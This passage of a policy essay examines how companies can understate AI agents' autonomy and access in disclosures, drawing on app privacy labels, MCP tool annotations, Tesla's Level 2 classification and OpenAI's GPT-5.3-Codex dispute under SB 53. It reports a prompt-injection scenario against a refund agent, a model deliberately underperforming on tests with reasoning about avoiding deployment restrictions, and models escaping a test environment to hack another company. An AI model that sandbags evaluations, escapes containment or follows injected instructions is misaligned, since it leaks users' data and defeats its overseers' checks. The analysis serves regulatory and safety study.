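| Feng and colleagues | 4, because the user only approves | 2, because the user can take over the browser | 5, if it passes a test with no purchases in it |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3, because it needs input on the critical decision | A.2, because the manual tells users to stay ready to take over | A.4, because it does everything alone until it has to pay |
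| Interface | 3 or 4 | 3, because the user is still in charge of the money | 4, because the agent decides how to do everything else |
| Zheng and colleagues | Allowed autonomy 3, capability 4 | 3, quoting only allowed autonomy | 4, quoting only capability |

The level 2 reading is strained, but it has some support. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, which also worked in a browser, at level 2, and a user's ability to take control at any point is a feature of that level. ChatGPT Agent, which also asks for approval at checkout, is the closest real product in the survey by Staufer and colleagues, and they gave it a range of levels 2 to 4.

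The company can support the A.2 reading by adding one sentence to the manual, whether or not any user obeys it. Interface's text doesn't settle whether the agent is at 3 or 4, because it gives user approval of financial transactions as an example of what a "Level 3 or 4" agent might have. On the ExxonMobil scale, allowed autonomy of 3 is accurate only if the agent's unapproved steps are reversible or the company has some way to limit the damage. The user may be able to delete a shop account easily, but can't take back an address given to the shop. If the company has no way to limit that damage, the agent belongs at 4.

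If the law let each company choose its scale, this company could file its agent as level 2 and advertise it as level 5 without changing it. Requiring a single scale would help, but the agent's possible ratings on the user-role scale alone still range from 2 to 5. The law would also have to specify whether a control counts if people don't use it.

### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues applied the user-role scale to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using documentation, websites, demos and other public information, but did not test how the agents behaved. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the developers had four weeks to correct the drafts. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The levels therefore depend heavily on what companies chose to publish,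 and a misleading description could have given a product the wrong level.

Even with Feng on the team, most entries were ranges. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents were at 4 or 5. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, was at the top because users could do little to steer it once it started.

A single product could cover several levels. Ordinary chat was level 1, while the same product's "deep research" mode could be level 3 to 5. Claude Code ranged from level 1 in its planning mode to level 4 with automatic approval switched on.

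The split between design and use was sharpest in software that businesses use to build their own agents. While an employee sets up the triggers and limits, the software only assists, so it is at level 1 or 2. The finished agent starts working when an email arrives or a database changes, often at levels 3 to 5 and with nobody involved. HubSpot's Breeze was at levels 1 to 3 during design and level 5 in use. Its default settings require approval, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

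Breeze was also one of four agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent while it was running. The only control that level 5 requires is an off-switch, so the scale has no level for an agent that its user can't stop.

Companies published much less about safety than about what their products do. Of the 240 safety fields (eight for each agent), 135 had no public information. Business platforms lacked information in 66% of their fields, browser agents in 60% and chat assistants in 44%, so the two groups that reached level 5 most often also disclosed the least about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information in only one. A company with an empty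 field may still have tested its agent, but buyers and regulators can't learn about that testing from public sources.

### Asking for one level per product

These ranges are a serious problem for any rule that asks for one level per product. Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on one of these business platforms. The platform's developer can truthfully report level 2, because it sells a tool for designing agents. The shop has used that tool to make a level 5 agent and may not realize it has anything to report. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product that neither company fully controls or can see into. The rule would have to make one of them responsible for reporting the agent in use. The shop is probably the better choice, because it sets the triggers and knows whether a clerk approves the refunds.

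Even with the right company filing, the rule has to specify which level it wants:

- **The highest level the product can reach.** This is hard to understate, but Claude Code, Breeze and the chat products with a research mode would all report 4 or 5. A business that approved every action would get the same label as one that approved nothing.
- **The level under default settings.** Breeze would look like an agent that always asks first. Anthropic's figures on how often experienced users approve everything automatically show how far practice can drift from a default.
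- **The level at which people use it most.** This is closer to what readers want to know, but it requires usage records. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents gave users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they hit a limit, so a regulator would have to get the records from the company.
- **A range.** Li and colleagues allow this in their own classification of agent platforms when common set-ups fall into different categories. It is accurate, but "1 to 5" tells a reader almost nothing.

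A better approach is to ask for a level for each kind of task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy as the owner's choice for each task, and defines six levels by the rights a system exercises with no person involved at the moment of action. A system can read data at every level, use tools from level 3, take actions from level 4 and delegate work from level 5. The shop could then report that its agent answers questions about orders and issues refunds up to $50 on its own, but needs a clerk's approval for larger refunds.

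That takes more work, and a company could still choose groups that suit it, for example by putting a few risky payments in with thousands of harmless lookups. But a reader of the shop's form would see that the agent can pay out money without approval, which a single rating of level 4 might or might not mean.

### Which deciding facts hold up

Whatever a scale measures, its levels are easier to trust if outsiders can observe the facts behind them, the company can't change those facts with a setting, and they stay true after an update. None of these scales does well on all three tests.

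| Deciding fact | Can an outsider observe it? | Can a setting change it? | Does it survive an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's role (Feng and colleagues) | Mostly, if the public can try the product | Yes | Often, if the controls and tools stay the same |
| Tasks the agent can do alone (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Only by testing against an agreed list | The required oversight, yes; the ability, mostly no | No, because a better model can raise it |
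| Scope, control and access (Interface) | Partly | Yes | Not if the update adds tools |
| Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) | Rarely, because it is an internal decision | Yes, by design | Yes, until the company changes its mind |
| Capability (Zheng and colleagues) | Only by testing | Mostly no, unless it removes tools | No, because a better model can raise it |

Capability is the hardest of these to alter with a setting, but a capability rating goes out of date quickly, and a company that filed accurately in January could have the wrong level after its next model release. Allowed autonomy is easy to change. Zheng and colleagues deliberately avoided tying their levels to particular models or benchmarks, and they count it as an advantage that a company can move a system from A2 to A3 and back without reassessing what it can do. That is convenient for the company's managers, but a regulator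 looking at an A2 filing would have no way of knowing that the system had moved to A3 the next day.

Feng and colleagues treat updates more strictly. Under their proposal, a new tool or working environment would invalidate an agent's certificate and the developer would have to reapply, with a faster process for minor changes. Developers whose products change every few weeks could still be renewing certificates almost constantly.

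Changes to settings are a harder problem because some of them are good. Interface hopes that developers facing more liability at level 5 will add approval steps and offer agents at level 3 or 4 instead. An approval step that the customer can't switch off does reduce autonomy, but if the customer can easily turn it off in a menu, the developer gets the lower level for an agent that can still act without approval.

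The user's role still seems the best of these facts to build a category on, because outsiders can check much of it by using the product. Its main weakness is that the level changes with the product's settings. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking companies to report, for each kind of task, the level at the loosest setting customers can choose and the share of work customers do at that setting. A company could find the level from its own menus, but reporting the share would require usage records that an outsider can check.

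## Access categories: declared permissions and enforced permissions

A disclosure form could cover the refund agent's access, which its autonomy level leaves out, with five questions:

| Question | Narrow access | Broad access | What software can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent change things, or only read them? | Looks up orders | Edits orders and issues refunds | A login with no right to make changes |
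| Can someone undo its changes? | Drafts a reply for a clerk | Sends money to a customer | Only partly, for example with a delay before payment |
| How far does it reach? | The shop's order system | Any website | A network block on everything else |
| Whose credentials does it use? | Its own limited login | An employee's full login | A separate login for each agent |
| Can it spend money? | No payment tool | Unlimited refunds | A daily cap in the payment system |

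The second question leaves the most room for argument. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a code repository as reversible, but not an agent's commands to a chemical plant. Refunds fall in between. The shop can cancel a refund that hasn't left its account, but it may never recover one that the customer has spent. A company that wanted a low category would call both kinds of refund reversible. That would be harder if the form asked how long the shop has to cancel an action.

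### Two lists on the same app page

Suppose a shop reports that its agent can't refund more than $500 a day. The limit is a declared permission if it rests on the shop's word, or on a written instruction that the model might not follow. It is an enforced permission if the payment system rejects any refund from the agent's login that would bring the day's total above $500, and records each attempt.

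Google Play, the Android app store, publishes both a declared list and an enforced one. Developers fill in a "Data Safety" form about the data their app collects and shares. The store also generates a permission list automatically from the app's manifest, a file in which the developer requests access to things like location (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, 2024). Developers write both the form and the manifest, but Android blocks an app from using any protected function that the developer didn't request in the manifest. A map app works as before if its developer leaves location off the form, but it can't get the user's location if the developer leaves that request out of the manifest. A developer can therefore shorten the permission list only by giving up the access.

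That argument rests on how the list works, not on a measured error rate. The list has gaps, since some Android functions return personal data without requiring any permission. It is also harder to read than the form. Arkalakis and colleagues cite research in which most users couldn't tell what each group of permissions allowed.

Enforcing permissions does little to prevent overstatement. A company that wants to impress investors can give its agent a login to every company system, and the disclosure will accurately list broad access that the agent never uses. This is a smaller problem for a safety regulator, because the agent could still misuse permissions it doesn't need.

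### How accurate privacy labels turned out to be

In app privacy labels, companies declare access in fixed categories, and nobody enforces the answers. Apple introduced its labels in December 2020, and Google's form took effect in July 2022. Google's form has 14 categories covering 38 types of data, according to *Disclosure Divergence* (2026). Apple states that it has not verified the labels, and Google holds developers alone responsible for theirs.

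The most direct way to check a label is to run the app. For *Lalaine* (2022), Xiao, Li and colleagues installed apps on modified iPhones, had software tap through each one for three minutes, and recorded what data left the phone. Of the 5,102 apps they fully tested, 3,423 (67%) had labels that didn't match their behavior. Of these labels, 3,281 omitted data the app sent, 1,628 gave the wrong purposes, and 677 gave only some of the purposes; some labels had more than one of these faults.

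The 67% figure can't be applied to the whole App Store because Xiao and colleagues started with 366,685 apps and sampled only from those that used sensitive functions or had labels that disagreed with their privacy policies. On the other hand, three minutes of tapping through an app probably misses some of the data it collects.

Arkalakis and colleagues ran almost 5,000 Android apps and found at least one discrepancy between the app's behavior and its disclosure form in 81% of them. In 69.2% of the apps, the form didn't fully cover the data collected, and in 43.1% it didn't fully cover the data shared. Google's rules may have allowed some of these omissions, because the researchers counted any undisclosed access. Google exempts data that stays on the phone, data that a company processes only "ephemerally", and data that goes to a "service provider". It also exempts sharing that the user has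 agreed to, but 79.4% of the apps with incomplete forms never asked for consent.

A reader of the form can see neither exempt transfers nor forbidden ones. A service-provider exemption would be even more harmful on a form for agents, because many of the tools agents use are services run by other companies.

Comparing the label with the app's own privacy policy takes less work, but it can't show which of the two is right. In *See No Evil*, a review for Mozilla, Stopper and Caltrider (2023) made this comparison by hand for 40 of the most popular apps on Google Play. They rated the match poor for 16, in need of improvement for 15 and acceptable for six, and they couldn't grade the other three. According to Minecraft's label, the game shared no data, but the Microsoft privacy statement that covers it described sharing data with subsidiaries and vendors. Mozilla also asked Google how many apps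 it had reviewed for such discrepancies and how often it had taken action, but Google gave no numbers in its answers.

In *PrivPRISM*, Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison and found discrepancies in nearly 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. They also searched the games' code for requests for sensitive data. The privacy policies disclosed 66.8% of these potential accesses, while the forms disclosed only 36.4%.

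Other recent work also finds that labels leave out more than policies do. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), a study of Spanish mobile apps, found that 52.4% had a policy disclosing something the label omitted, while 25.4% had a label disclosing something the policy omitted. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, cites a study of 474,669 iPhone apps in which 97% of those labeled "Data Not Collected" had policies indicating that they did collect data.

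Part of this gap may be harmless, because one policy often covers all of a company's products and may list data that a particular app never collects. Tests of running apps avoid that problem. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) monitored apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and found 1,127 instances of an app collecting a type of data that its label didn't mention. In another 658 instances, across 64 apps, the developer had explicitly denied collecting the data.

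### Mistakes and motives

Few of these errors can be shown to be strategic. Developers are responsible for all the data their app collects, including data collected by outside suppliers' code, but Xiao and colleagues found that they often don't know what that code does. Of 18 suppliers' guides to filling in the label, 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. Code from one supplier, Flurry Analytics, collected precise location from 76 apps, but the supplier didn't tell developers in its guide to declare location. Definitions can also be confusing. Silva and colleagues cite a study by Khedkar and colleagues in which developers struggled with Google's abstract wording, and one by Khandelwal and colleagues in which 60% of more than 100,000 apps reported different practices in Apple's store and Google's.

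Suppliers don't cause all the discrepancies, though. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of them to the app's own core code. When honest mistakes are this common, a wrong label is no longer a sign of bad faith, so a dishonest developer is hard to identify.

A shop that builds its refund agent with other companies' tools would be in much the same position as these developers. It would have to fill in its form partly from what the suppliers say their tools do.

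### Tools that describe themselves

Agents' software already has to decide how far to trust such descriptions. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents in their survey supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers a list of tools, and the agent's software, called the client, fetches the list and passes it to the model. The server's developer can attach "annotations" to each tool, four of which describe risk:

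| Annotation | What it claims if true | Value if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True |

A tool that looks up orders is read-only, but a refund tool makes changes, and repeating a call to it might pay the customer twice. None of the four covers credentials or money.

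A client may skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool, so a developer who wants people to use a tool without interruption has a reason to label it read-only even if it is not. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification dated 28 July 2026, states that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers."

In a March blog post, the standard's maintainers warn that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight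 to give it. A business can reasonably rely on hints from servers it runs itself. When a claim has to be true, the maintainers recommend enforcing it, for example by cutting off network access or running the tool in a sandbox (an isolated environment).

A disclosure form could copy MCP's cautious defaults by counting a blank answer as the broadest access, just as it could count an undisclosed autonomy level as level 5. The regulator would have to apply that rule more consistently than MCP clients do. Many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they assume the worst about those servers' tools.

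MCP also allows a tool list that is closer to an enforced one. A server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's login permits, and the specification separately requires servers to control access. An inspector could request the list using the refund agent's login and compare it with the shop's form.

### Knowing which agent is calling

Websites could provide another check if they can recognize the agent. If the shop declares that its agent never leaves the order system, a website's record of a visit from that agent would prove the declaration false.

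Most agents don't make it easy for websites to identify them. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had a published, stable user-agent string (the text that identifies a browser to a website) and published IP addresses. Six used strings resembling those of Google's Chrome browser, along with home or local IP addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Browser Use's developer advertised that the agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

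A user-agent string is weak evidence of who sent a request, because any program can copy one. A digital signature is much harder to fake, but only ChatGPT Agent, of the 30 agents, signed its requests. OpenAI keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software signs each web request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Someone without the private key can't produce a signature that passes the check.

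The signature confirms where a request came from, but not what else the agent can reach or whether a person approved the visit. A signed request shows that the agent visited the site, but a lack of signed requests doesn't show that it stayed away, since the company could have sent unsigned ones. The law could require companies to sign every request, but websites would still struggle to spot violations.

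### How narrow access becomes broad

Enforced permissions can also together allow more than they seem to. MCP's maintainers point to what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, is exposed to content from strangers, and can send information out. The combination is dangerous because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions an attacker has hidden in the content.

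Suppose the refund agent has separate tools for looking up customer records, reading email and sending replies. Each looks ordinary on a form. A fraudster sends an email telling the agent to look up other customers' addresses and include them in its reply. If the agent follows the instruction, it leaks the addresses without exceeding any of its permissions. Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack on an agent with a calendar tool and a tool that runs code, using an instruction in the description of a calendar event.

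The maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session, meaning all the tools an agent has available at once. A form that only listed tools one by one would miss the risk of combining them, so it should also include a question about whether any agent, or any group of agents that can pass messages to each other, has all three parts of the trifecta.

A single tool can give an agent such broad access that a company's other answers on the form become meaningless. An agent that can run any command on a computer can read, change, delete or send whatever its account allows, yet the company could truthfully list this as one tool. Unless a sandbox limits what the commands can reach, the form should place the tool in the broadest access category.

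Users can widen access after the company has filed. Many combine tools from several MCP servers in one session, including servers that the agent's developer has never seen. The tools on a server can also change. The MCP specification recommends that servers notify clients of changes, but nobody notifies a regulator.

As with autonomy levels, the developer can report the loosest setting, but the shop would have to report which tools and logins it has connected. The shop can get most of this information from its own account records.

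## When a lower autonomy level removes a duty: driving automation and AI safety frameworks

A company gains most from understating autonomy when a legal duty begins at the next level up. Two disputes in California were about such a boundary. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that software it marketed as "Full Self-Driving" was driver assistance, which kept the software outside the rules for testing autonomous cars. OpenAI decided that a new coding model lacked "long-range autonomy" and so didn't need safeguards that critics thought OpenAI's own safety policy required.

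### How carmakers get their levels

SAE publishes its driving levels in a standard called J3016, which divides driving into separate jobs and gives each one to a person or to the car's software. In the edition from SAE International (2021), the levels work like this:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
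| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and software | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | Software | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | Software | Software | A person who must be ready to drive | Limited conditions |
| 4, high automation | Software | Software | Software | Limited conditions |
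| 5, full automation | Software | Software | Software | Wherever a person could drive |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is Level 1. Adding automatic steering that keeps the car in its lane makes the system Level 2. The driver of a Level 2 car must still watch the road the whole time and correct the software's mistakes. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must take over when the software signals them to.

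Level 2 and Level 3 systems can feel much alike to the driver. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi et al., 2026) points out that some newer Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel and may start lane changes on their own. The paper warns that marketing can exploit this confusion. It cites a survey, from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

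The carmaker sets a driving feature's level by deciding what it expects of the driver. In clause 8.2 of J3016, SAE states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. SAE's reason is that nobody can specify tests that would conclusively verify a feature's level. Poor performance therefore doesn't automatically change the label. A Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 after it meets a road it can't handle, and a driver who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. By the same reasoning, a shop could classify its refund agent as supervised because it designed the agent to have a clerk check its decisions, even if the clerk never checks them.

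This is a reasonable way to define terms for engineers. SAE calls the levels "technical rather than legal" and stresses that they impose no requirements. But this approach causes problems when a government attaches duties to the levels.

Clause 8.2 guards against labels that are too low by barring a company from calling a Level 4 design Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it on the road. The rule was already in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the edition in force when Tesla wrote to the DMV. Without it, anyone could test a driverless taxi as "driver assistance" by putting an employee behind the wheel. But to apply the rule, a regulator has to know what the company intends the finished product to do.

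### What Tesla told the DMV

Tesla had sold an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. In October 2020 it began piloting City Streets, a feature that extended its automated driving from highways to ordinary roads. California requires a permit to test Level 3 or higher automation on public roads. Permit holders must report their disengagements every year, which are the times when the software gave up control or the test driver took it back.

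In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla classified City Streets as Level 2 because the driver still had to watch the road, and said it expected the finished version to stay at Level 2. In its 14 December letter, it promised to seek permits for any feature at Level 3 or above. Tesla reported no disengagements for 2020.

Tesla was tracking disengagements, however. California DMV (2021) released an official's notes of a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. By then the pilot had 824 cars, most of them with employees, and participants had driven more than 153,000 miles. Tesla's representatives said the company logged each time the feature failed or a driver deactivated it, and one of them, CJ Moore, called these events "disengagements". A permit holder testing a Level 3 car would have had to report them, but Tesla did not have to.

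DMV staff also asked about Elon Musk's public claims that Tesla would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. Moore answered that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality", and Tesla's team said the company was still firmly at Level 2. The team said Tesla's cars would have to drive roughly one or two million miles per driver interaction to reach higher levels. The entire pilot covered less than a sixth of one million miles.

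J3016 sets a system's level by the role the designer has given the driver, but Tesla's team used a different criterion, which was how reliable the software would have to become. Under that criterion, a company could aim for a driverless car and still call every version Level 2 until the software was nearly perfect. Clause 8.2 rules this out for a Level 4 design under test. Reliability does have one advantage over design intent, because the DMV could have checked it against Tesla's disengagement figures if Tesla had been required to file them.

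The DMV didn't challenge the label. In a letter of 21 April 2021, it noted that Tesla had reiterated the Level 2 classification "notwithstanding other public messaging" about full automation, and encouraged the company to communicate clearly with customers.

### Tesla's defense and the 2025 decision

Tesla had a good argument that Level 2 was accurate, because City Streets needed constant supervision. SAE also classifies each feature separately, so a plan to sell a driverless feature later doesn't raise the level of the one in the car today.

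Tesla's advertising weakened this argument. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's marketing from May 2021 described a system "designed to be able to" make short and long trips with "no action required" from the person in the driver's seat. SAE assigns levels by what a system is designed to do, and a system designed to do this would be Level 4 or 5. Either Tesla was wrong to call the pilot software Level 2, or its marketing misled customers. Tesla could avoid this conclusion by treating City Streets and the advertised system as different features, but few buyers would have known to distinguish them.

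The DMV challenged Tesla's advertising by filing accusations against its manufacturer and dealer licenses in November 2023. Tesla argued that it had always told drivers to supervise the car, that the DMV had known about the product names for years without objecting, and that the US Constitution's free speech protections covered its wording.

After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licenses for 30 days. The California DMV adopted those findings on 16 December 2025, but it permanently stayed the manufacturer suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced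 in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licenses.

The decision establishes only that Tesla overstated its cars' autonomy to customers, and none of this proves that it understated their autonomy to the DMV. The department argued that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran and still can't, which supports the Level 2 label. Tesla had to change its product names because of the overstatement, nearly five years after the disputed advertising began. A requirement to print "Level 2" in every advertisement, like the single public label discussed earlier, would have shown buyers the contradiction from the start.

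### Whether the design-intent gap is still open

Federal policy has long let carmakers choose the level. Under the US Department of Transportation's 2016 guidance, manufacturers determined their own levels using SAE's definitions, and the road-safety agency NHTSA would advise them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. Carmakers could ignore that advice more easily than an order.

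Two later changes reduced what a company can gain from the gap. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 as well as at Level 3 and above, although fewer kinds of crash must be reported at Level 2. In 2022, California passed a law against naming or marketing a partly automated feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. The crash rule is the more useful model for AI agents. If a duty applies on both sides of a boundary, a company has much less reason to care which side its product is on, and the regulator has less need to work out what the company intended.

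Neither change replaces design intent with a test of what the car does, and no other California or federal rule appears to have done so. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published in September, doesn't do so either. It rewrites the short descriptions of the levels, and the one for Level 2 now mentions "continual driver supervision", but it still bases the driver's role on the system's design and "not necessarily" on what the driver actually does. The gap therefore remains, though it's less valuable than it was in 2020.

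### SB 53 makes companies follow their own rules

California took its driving automation categories from an outside engineering body, but it lets developers of the most advanced AI models write their own. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic harm. Such harm means incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). A company must then follow its own framework and must not make misleading statements about whether it has.

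The policy analyst Dean Ball defends this approach, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, so people who understand it should take the lead. But the approach also gives companies a reason to promise less. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), the watchdog group the Midas Project describes what it regards as examples. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance that was much thinner than its voluntary policy, so the law did not cover its most detailed commitments. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the law allows companies to do more than their legal frameworks require. But an inspector who checked only the binding document would learn little about whether the company had kept the commitments in its voluntary policy.

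A framework can also put pressure on the people who classify the models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. xAI set a limit on how often a model could lie in a standard test. One week after publishing the limit, it released a coding model that exceeded it, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. As with Tesla's Level 2 label, the company's account of what its product was for determined whether a rule applied.

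Gallagher puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. With the 10% chance of detection used in the refund-agent example, that fine deters a violation only if the company gains less than $100,000 from it. Repeated violations could bring larger total fines, and a public finding against a company would hurt its reputation, but skipping a safeguard on a leading model could easily save more than $100,000.

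### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by how much harm they could enable in areas such as cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company has committed to putting safeguards in place before it releases a model rated "High". Chief executive Sam Altman said on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

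OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, was more guarded. It said the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but was treating it as High because it couldn't rule that out. Altman's post may have been shorthand, but it gave the public a stronger claim about what the model could do than the report gave its readers.

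The dispute concerned safeguards for the model's use inside OpenAI. A model that is good at hacking could do serious damage there if it were misaligned, or pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It might sabotage safety research or copy itself out of the company's computers. The Midas Project complained that a High rating in cybersecurity triggered a duty to guard against this, and that OpenAI had deployed the model without the required safeguards.

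OpenAI replied that the critics had misread its policy. In the system card, it called the existing wording "ambiguous" and said its "intended meaning" was to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

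The condition makes some technical sense. A model that can break into a server but loses track of its plan after a few minutes probably can't carry out a long campaign of sabotage. But OpenAI published its explanation in the same document that announced the first model the duty might apply to. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

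OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, including all internal use of Codex through the standard software. But the checks ran after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that they didn't prevent harm well enough to meet the standard it would need for internal deployment. Its compliance therefore depended heavily on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

### What the tests showed about autonomy

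OpenAI had no direct test of that claim. It wrote, "We do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy," and said it had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests agents on tasks done through a computer's command line. An OpenAI spokesperson said internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

Some evidence in the system card supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI ran GPT-5.3-Codex through 15 simulated multi-step attacks on computer networks. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of them, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult security tasks after "tens of hours of analysis", but OpenAI doesn't explain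 how often the center's experts stepped in to guide it.

Other results support OpenAI. The security firm Irregular gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them. In Irregular's other challenges, the model sometimes stopped before finishing, often because it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. The testers then had to restart it, which makes it poorly suited to working alone for days.

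OpenAI never specified how long "long-range" is, so careful readers could reasonably disagree about the label, and no length of run could contradict it. If OpenAI had set the limit at eight hours of unassisted work, the government's result would have called for a closer look at who was guiding the model.

A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model may have underperformed deliberately. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo didn't report the same behavior on tests of autonomy, but it remains possible there.

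OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had reached High in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model had, which brought in safeguards against misuse by customers. It also had no robust way to tell whether the model had long-range autonomy, but it assumed the model didn't, which avoided stricter safeguards inside the company. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for treating the two uncertainties differently, but if a disclosure rule lets companies choose how to treat an untested ability, they will tend to choose the less burdensome answer.

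### The July incident and the request to change the law

Within six months, newer models provided stronger evidence of long-range autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described them trying different lines of attack over a weekend.

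The incident makes it very hard to argue that the newer models lacked long-range autonomy, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same in February. OpenAI's own reading of its policy therefore now seems to require the disputed safeguards for the newer models. Johnston asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI told Nolan that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

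The February complaint appears not to have led to an official ruling. At the time, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. According to Politico, as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the July hack didn't trigger the state's disclosure or enforcement rules. OpenAI had disclosed the hack voluntarily.

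On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, thinks the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but also that the safeguards may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

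As described, the proposed monitoring duty wouldn't depend on an autonomy category, so a developer couldn't avoid it by declaring that a model lacks long-range autonomy. That would be an improvement, but OpenAI wants the law to define serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, one of the dangers OpenAI describes in the system card, wouldn't fit that definition.

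### Who defined the category and who could disprove it

| | Tesla's City Streets | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | SAE, an outside body | OpenAI |
| Who applied it? | Tesla | OpenAI |
| What did the lower category avoid? | A testing permit for the feature and yearly disengagement reports | Safeguards for use inside the company |
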